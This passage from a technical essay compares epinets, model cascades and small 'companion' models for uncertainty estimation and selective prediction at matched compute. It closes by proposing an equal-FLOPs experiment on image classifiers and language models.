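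On ImageNet, an epinet predicted such combinations of labels better than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. But it hardly changed the error rate or the NLL for single images. Selective prediction usually judges one answer at a time, so an epinet's averaged probabilities don't help much with it. How much the probabilities vary with z before averaging could still help to rank answers, though the main results don't include a test of this. Epinets have a clearer use in choosing which examples to label next, and *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) attaches one to a language model for this purpose.

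The extra compute depends on how many values of z the system draws. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) describes the epinet as several orders of magnitude smaller than its base model, but uses 1,000 draws per prediction. The ImageNet epinet has 50 hidden units, 30 random numbers and 1,000 classes, so one draw takes roughly 3 million multiply-accumulates. A thousand draws take about 3 billion, compared with about 4 billion for one pass of a ResNet-50. Thirty draws would add only about 2% to the compute for that pass.

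An epinet's trained part can use only what the base model has already extracted from the image. If the base model has missed a deer's antlers, that part can't detect them, but a companion that processes the image itself might. However, a few dozen draws from an epinet take far less compute than running any of the companions in the Duo studies.

### Cascades

In a cascade, the small model answers first, and the system calls the large one only if the small model's confidence is below a threshold. Let c be the small model's compute relative to the large one's, and q the share of inputs passed to the large model. The average compute per input is c + q, compared with 1 for the large model alone and 1 + c for a Duo. With c = 0.1 and q = 0.4, a cascade uses half the compute of the large model.

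Wang and colleagues built cascades from off-the-shelf image classifiers. One cascade, which starts with an EfficientNet-B3 and can call up to three B5 networks, matched B7's accuracy with an average of 6.9 billion FLOPs per image instead of 37 billion. The B3 alone handled 67% of the images, and 5.5% needed all four networks. Average time per image fell from 127 to 23 milliseconds.

A cascade can be slower than a single model on the hardest images. One cascade that matched B6 averaged 4.1 billion FLOPs per image but needed 25.9 billion for the hardest images, compared with 19.1 billion for B6. Another cascade, designed with a limit on worst-case compute, matched B6 with an average of 4.2 billion FLOPs and a maximum of 15.0 billion.

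An operator who already runs a cascade needs no extra compute for the companion, because the small model's logits are available whenever the large model runs. Combining the two models' logits takes almost no arithmetic. Wang and colleagues' cascades already average the logits of all the models used so far, with equal weights. Replacing the equal weights with fitted ones would turn the last stage into a Duo at no extra compute.

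In a cascade, the large model sees only inputs on which the small model was unsure, so the operator should fit the weights on those inputs and not on a general validation set. The small model probably has less to contribute on these inputs, because the cascade has already used its confidence to select them, but the answer it leans towards can still be informative.

The inputs that stop early have the opposite problem. The large model never processes them, so their confidence comes from the small model alone, and its confident errors go unchecked. The two stages also need separate calibration, so that a confidence of 0.9 means the same thing whichever model produced it. Wang and colleagues scored predictions only on accuracy, which doesn't reveal either problem.

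An operator who now runs the large model on every input should also compare adding a companion with switching to a cascade. A Duo with c = 0.1 takes 1.1 times the large model's compute. A cascade with the same small model that passes on 40% of inputs could run two large models on each of those and take 0.9 times the large model's compute. Whether its uncertainty estimates would be better than the Duo's depends on how often the small model is confidently wrong.

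### A test at equal compute

A direct test would give each option the same FLOPs and score them in the same way. Suppose the companion adds 15%.

| Version | Average FLOPs | Fitted on the validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.00 | Nothing |
| Base model, temperature-scaled | 1.00 | One temperature |
| Base model with companion | 1.15 | Two fusion weights |
| Enlarged base model, temperature-scaled | 1.15 | One temperature |
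| Base model, with a second copy for borderline inputs | 1.15 | Threshold and one temperature for each stage |

Both Duo studies measured the companion's contribution, which is the difference between the second and third rows. Nobody has reported the difference between the third and fourth rows. The last row covers running a second large model on only 15% of inputs.

The enlarged model is the hardest version to obtain. EfficientNets make this easier because one number controls their depth, width and image resolution. Raising that number by 0.25 adds about 18% to the FLOPs. Wang and colleagues already included both B0 and a network enlarged by this amount in one of their searches, so a small version of the test would need little new training. The test should also include a larger base model, because enlargement helps small models most.

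Most researchers can't pre-train a language model 15% larger than an existing one, but they could fine-tune and temperature-scale several released sizes from one family, then estimate the missing size's result from the trend. The language-model Duo experiments suggest that the comparison could be close. On ARC-C, the 1.5-billion-parameter companion was 72% accurate and the 7-billion-parameter base model 87%. If accuracy kept rising at that rate, 22% more FLOPs would add about 2 points, cutting the error rate from 13% to about 11%. If NLL fell by the same proportion, it would drop by about 15%, compared with the 5% that the companion achieved. This estimate favours the larger model, because gains usually shrink as models grow, but even a third of that drop would match the companion.

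All versions should use the same validation labels and the same test inputs, including some from a shifted source. NLL, AURC and SAC@98 are the fairest measures for comparing them. AUROC is fair only for comparing versions that give the same answers, such as the base model with and without a companion that adjusts only its confidence. Training each version several times would show whether the differences exceed chance, and timing the versions on one machine would show whether equal FLOPs also means equal waiting time.
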